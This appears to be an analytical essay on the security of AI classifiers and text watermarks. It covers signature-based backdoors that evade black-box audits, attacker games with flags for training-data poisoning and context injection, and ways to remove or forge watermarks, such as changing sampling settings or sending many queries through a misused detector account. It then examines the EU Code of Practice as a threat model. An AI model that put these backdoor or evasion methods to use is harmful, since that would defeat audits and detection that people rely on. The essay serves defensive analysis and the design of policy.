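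An attacker who alters the rest of the input needs a new matching signature, which no efficient program can forge. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find that signature by trying every possibility, and then the old adversarial examples work again. Here the signature scheme protects the classifier, whereas in the 2022 construction it hides a backdoor.

A car can't always reject a suspicious road sign, so Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited computing power make it wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Garg and colleagues prove that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some computational problems are hard on average, so a defence of this kind must rely on some hardness assumption.

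It is an open question whether photographs allow anything similar. A camera could sign its pictures, which would stop an attacker from altering them afterwards. But if somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera will sign a genuine photograph of the altered sign.

### How far do the theorems reach?

The signature backdoor is the most relevant result for real models, because it works on any classifier and relies on a very weak assumption. It means that a good result on a black-box audit can't rule out a backdoor by a competent trainer, although a careless one may leave traces that a simple test will find. A buyer therefore needs some control over the training or a way to neutralise backdoors.

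The three-way theorem is more general, but its guarantees are much weaker. In its formal version, the defence lets a batch of ordinary questions through at least 13 times in 24 and misses a harmful batch at most 11 times in 24. Raising the alarm on a coin toss would give 12 in 24 for both. The watermark test clears somebody who trained independently at least 21 times in 24, but it may also clear a thief up to 19 times in 24, which makes it too unreliable for use in court. The theorem also allows the available scheme to change with the size of the input, and guarantees only that one of the three works for at least a third of sizes.

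Gluch and Goldwasser's October 2026 revision simplifies the choice for classification to either a defence or a transferable attack. One of these exists when the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's budget. The revision also constructs a generative task with neither, so the result doesn't extend to language models in general.

Most of these results also depend on hardness assumptions. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies, which found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, say they pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which the findings do not affect, by the first half of 2027.

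The US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into cryptographic weaknesses, according to a New York Times report cited by AFP (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

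The statement doesn't name the affected schemes, so outsiders can't tell which AI defences, if any, are at risk. A theorem that needs only one-way functions would still apply if any single scheme failed, because a designer could switch to another. The white-box Fourier backdoor is more vulnerable to such a failure because it depends on one particular problem.

A backdoored classifier can't switch to a new signature scheme after it has been delivered. If cryptanalysts later broke its scheme, an auditor with the weights could forge a signature and expose the backdoor, but anyone else with the weights could also use the backdoor.

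## How should a threat model be written and tested, and what do current rules ask for?

A company that plans to watermark its chatbot's text should write down which attackers it has in mind before anyone tests the watermark. Otherwise the testers will pick the attacker, and designers who test their own work have often picked a weak one. The table gives a threat model for a case where universities use the company's detector to check essays. The numbers are illustrative.

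| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Parties | The provider, which marks text and runs the detector; the universities; honest students; a remover; a forger |
| Secret | The watermark key and nothing else |
| Knowledge | The marking and detection algorithms and the detector's threshold |
| Access to the chatbot | 30,000 marked responses to any prompts, at any setting the provider offers |
| Access to the detector | 1,000 yes-or-no answers, through a misused university account |
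| Effort | A week of preparation, then an hour per text on one graphics card, with any publicly available model |
| Minimum quality | A remover keeps at least 90% of the content; a forger's text is fluent and makes a claim chosen in advance |
| False positive rate | At most 1 in 1,000 on human-written texts of 400 tokens or more |
| Success | The remover wins if the detector misses the text; the forger wins if it flags a text whose chosen claim appears in no marked response |

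Some of these entries come from attacks that people have already tried. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab learned to forge the watermark with 30,000 queries, a risk nobody had studied for SynthID-Text.

The entry about settings matters because, as Anthropic warns, changing the sampling settings can make the watermark unreliable in some older Claude models. A student using the developer interface might avoid the watermark this way without rewriting any text, and a test at the default settings would not reveal this weakness.

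The forger succeeds if the altered medical leaflet still carries the watermark, so any watermark that survives one-word edits will fail this part of the test. The provider should tell the universities about this weakness.

### What one false alarm in a thousand means

At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that checks a million human-written essays flags about 1,000 of them. If the universities also receive 10,000 watermarked essays and the detector catches 9,000, one flag in ten is on an honest student's essay. If they receive only 1,000 watermarked essays and it catches 900, more than half of the flags are wrong.

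An honest student who hands in 50 essays over a degree has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag. Many research papers use a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, the detector would flag 50,000 of the million essays, and the student's chance of at least one false flag would be 92%.

Checking such a low rate takes many texts. If the detector flags none of 3,000 human-written essays, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A clean result on 100 essays is weak evidence, since it would happen about one time in eight even if the true rate were 2%. The essays should also resemble the ones that students will submit.

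### A published example

Diaa and colleagues state most of these entries in their August 2026 paper on watermarks in the meaning of sentences. Their main attacker can query neither the chatbot nor the detector, and has a fixed budget of model calls or trial rewrites. They write the chance of success as

p = Pr[z ≤ τ and Q ≥ q̄].

Here z is the attacked text's detection score, τ is the threshold for the chosen false positive rate, Q is the percentage of the content that survives, and q̄ is the minimum percentage that counts. A watermark is (ε, q̄)-robust against an attack if p is at most ε.

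This definition covers only one attack with one budget, not every efficient attacker as a cryptographic definition would. Diaa and colleagues acknowledge this and vary the attacks, budgets and quality limits.

Their stress test, in which the attacker holds the detector and its key, produced three different figures, and a report that left out the budget and the quality limit could truthfully give any of them. The attacker evaded the detector on 29.6% of documents with four trial rewrites per step, and on 85.4% with the largest budget. Fewer than half of those 85.4% kept enough of their content, so the success rate at that budget was 39.7%.

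The paper excludes forgery and key theft, and its main results use a false positive rate of 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would need a higher score to flag a text, so the same attacks would succeed more often.

Diaa and colleagues count the encoder, the model that turns sentences into points, as part of the secret in the two earlier schemes they build on. That stretches Kerckhoffs's principle, since a trained model is hard to replace. Keeping the encoder secret also didn't stop their attack, which used a public encoder as a substitute.

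### A general game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues proposed one security game in March 2026 for everything from classifiers to agents. They first define normal behaviour, which they call completeness, in a game without an attacker:

1. The challenger collects data and trains a model, in one or more rounds.
2. A program that has not seen the model writes a prompt and some context, such as a document for the model to read.
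3. The model answers, and a rule called φ decides whether the answer is valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless.

The system is p-complete if the answer is valid with probability at least p, no matter which efficient program generated the prompt. In the security game, an attacker always chooses the prompt and wins if the answer is invalid. Four optional flags give the attacker further powers.

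| Flag | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| see_model | See the model after a given round of training |
| inject_learn | Replace the training data in a given round |
| black_box | Query the finished model before choosing a prompt |
| inject_infer | Choose the context as well as the prompt |

The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus (1 − p). If a system is 95% complete (p = 0.95) and an attacker gets invalid answers 30% of the time, the advantage is 25 percentage points. The security figure means little without p, because a system that never gave a valid answer would have a p of zero and no attacker could gain any advantage over it.

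Separating the two games exposes a conflict over training data. One common definition of privacy requires that nobody who sees the model can tell which of two examples was in its training data. Villa and colleagues argue that a classifier that met this definition could not tell cats from dogs, because it could not learn from any example. They prefer to remove confidential data before training, or to define φ so that a leak counts as an invalid answer.

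They also sketch a proof that designers can combine a system that proposes answers with a filter that accepts or rejects them. If each is complete and secure for its own rule, the pair is complete and secure for both rules together. This could let a designer treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately, though the filter may have to be about as complex as the system it checks.

Several parts of the game remain undefined. No program can implement φ, so measuring an advantage requires human judges or an imperfect substitute. A second rule, ψ, cancels trivial wins. For example, someone who trains a model to claim that elephants can fly shouldn't win by getting it to repeat the claim. But Villa and colleagues don't specify which other wins are trivial, and this is hard to decide when the training data is poisoned.

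The game also leaves out attackers who have access to only part of the system. For example, a customer who runs a licensed copy of a model may have the weights but not the watermark key.

Applying the game to watermark removal would mean treating the detector as the AI system and the suspect text as the prompt. The rule φ would then have to determine whether a heavily edited text still counts as the chatbot's work. The flags are a useful common way to describe an attacker's powers, but a provider would still have to add the limits on effort, quality and false positives.

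### The European rules, read as a threat model

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

Independent experts wrote a code to help providers comply (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title, the code came out on 10 June 2026, the legal duty began on 2 August, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this period has ended. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*.

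Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found it adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, other providers must show that they use "alternative equivalently adequate means". Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, including itself.

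The next table sets the Code's requirements for text against the parts of the worked example.

| Part | What the Code specifies |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Copying, removal, regeneration and modification as examples; the provider chooses the plausible threats |
| Knowledge | Nothing |
| Access | Broad access to detectors, with exceptions for text |
| Effort | Nothing |
| Minimum quality | Nothing |
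| Error rates | "Low", with no number |
| Text length | 200 tokens or more |
| Success | The provider's own benchmarks, until recognised ones exist |

In the first half of Measure 3.3 of the Code, on robustness, signatories promise that their marks will survive "typical processing operations". For text, these include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Current text watermarks, including Claude's, cannot meet this promise if it is taken literally.

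However, the requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible". According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines broadly define this as what providers can implement with currently available technology and methods. The requirement therefore depends on the state of the art, which providers for now measure with their own tests.

The second half of the measure concerns malicious behaviour. The Code's glossary defines none of the four example attacks, though "copying" presumably means transferring a mark to other content. Signatories choose which threats to consider according to the type of content, the type of mark and where people will use it. A provider could decide that nobody would try to forge its watermark, and test only removal.

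Signatories must measure resistance to these attacks by whether their detectors can tell that someone has tampered with a mark. This measure works for signed metadata and some forgeries, but removing a text watermark leaves no mark to inspect. The Code also requires signatories to use the same error rates as in their ordinary tests, so a careful provider would report how often its detector misses attacked texts.

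### The 200-token threshold

Signatories do not have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues consider this the shortest length at which current methods have "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the threshold to fall.

Text length alone is a poor guide to whether a watermark will be detected. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector for Aaronson's rule would catch nearly all 200-token texts with two equally likely choices at every position, but only about one in a hundred if just one token in ten offered such a choice. The Code requires signatories to test content of varied length and meaning, which should reveal this difference. However, it sets no minimum for either kind of text.

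### Who may query a detector?

The Code generally requires signatories to offer a free detector to anyone who may see the content, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. For watermarks in plain text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. The stated reason is that these detectors are less reliable and could mislead the public. The restriction must end once better methods become standard.

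Anthropic uses this exception for its text detector. Organisations apply through a form, and the groups it lists as eligible largely match those in the Code.

Restricting access also makes attacks through the detector harder, but the Code requires signatories to give researchers, universities, the media and several other groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". It also encourages rate limits against malicious use and allows access controls, but does not explain how a provider should combine these with unlimited queries. A stolen university account could therefore give a forger far more than the 1,000 answers in the worked example.

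In each answer, signatories may show which parts of a text their system wrote. The Code suggests giving the public less detail, but the only reason it gives is to avoid confusing people. A stronger reason is that detailed scores make forgery much easier.

Privacy rules require the provider to delete each submitted text immediately after checking it. This protects a patient who submits a medical record, but also makes it harder to notice someone who submits hundreds of versions of one text. The Code allows minimal logs for security, which might include the detector's scores.

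By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They may do this by sending a text to several providers' detectors. If ten independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1 human-written text in 100 will trigger at least one of them. The Code also permits a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. This would avoid most of the extra false alarms if the signpost seldom appears by accident and is hard to forge.

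### What providers publish about errors

The Code requires signatories to measure error rates, document how they comply, and give regulators that documentation on a reasoned request. It doesn't require them to publish the rates.

The Code's vocabulary may also confuse readers. In a May 2026 study of marked text, the European Commission (2026) defined "effectiveness" as how well a technique distinguishes AI-generated text from human writing. Under the Code, a detector is effective if people can access and understand its results. The Code gives no numerical measure of effectiveness and covers accuracy under "reliability". A provider could therefore call a detector effective without saying how often it is wrong.

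Neither of Anthropic's two pages about its watermark gives a false positive rate, a detection rate or a minimum length. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that Anthropic hasn't published the watermark's settings either.

Publishing those settings would help outsiders check a claimed rate and would not reveal the key. In a basic SynthID-Text detector, the average of the secret bits in human text has an expected value of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/√(4mn) for n tokens and m tournament rounds. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the standard deviation is about 0.0065. A threshold of 0.52 would then give a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, if the bits are independent.

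Other companies have published more. Google DeepMind reported in its 2024 paper on SynthID-Text that the detector caught about 85% of 400-token texts from a small model at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI has disclosed how much synonym swaps reduce its detection rate. But a university can't compare these figures, because the models, texts and edits differ.

### Should every provider face the same attacker?

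The Code is flexible for good reasons. Filming a screen is a relevant attack on video but hardly on an essay, and a small company can't test everything. There are no recognised benchmarks for watermarks yet. If regulators fixed a list of attacks now, providers might tune their watermarks to it, as designers of image classifiers tuned their defences to attacks that had broken earlier ones. The list would also soon be out of date, possibly before the next review of the Code, which the Commission's AI Office plans to carry out at least every two years.

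These are mainly arguments against a fixed list of attacks. A shared threat model would instead specify the attacker's goals, access and budget, and what counts as success. The forgery game for digital signatures has worked this way since 1988. It doesn't specify the attack method, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Cost is also less of an obstacle for small companies because the Code lets a company that builds on somebody else's model rely on the model maker's tests. Relatively few providers would need to run the tests themselves.

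Without a common attacker to test against, each provider can choose one that suits its watermark, and two honest reports may not be comparable, as happened with the tests of fingerprints in language models. Regulators in different countries will also have to decide whether the methods of each company that hasn't signed the Code are equivalent to a standard that contains no numbers.

A common minimum, to which providers could add further threats, would keep most of the flexibility. For text, every provider could report detection rates at 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, on factual and free-form writing. Each could repeat the test after the best public model has rewritten the text while keeping 90% of the content, and report how often a forger with 30,000 marked responses succeeds. The Code already provides for a taskforce of signatories and for benchmarks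 endorsed by the AI Office, so the EU could add this minimum without changing the law.
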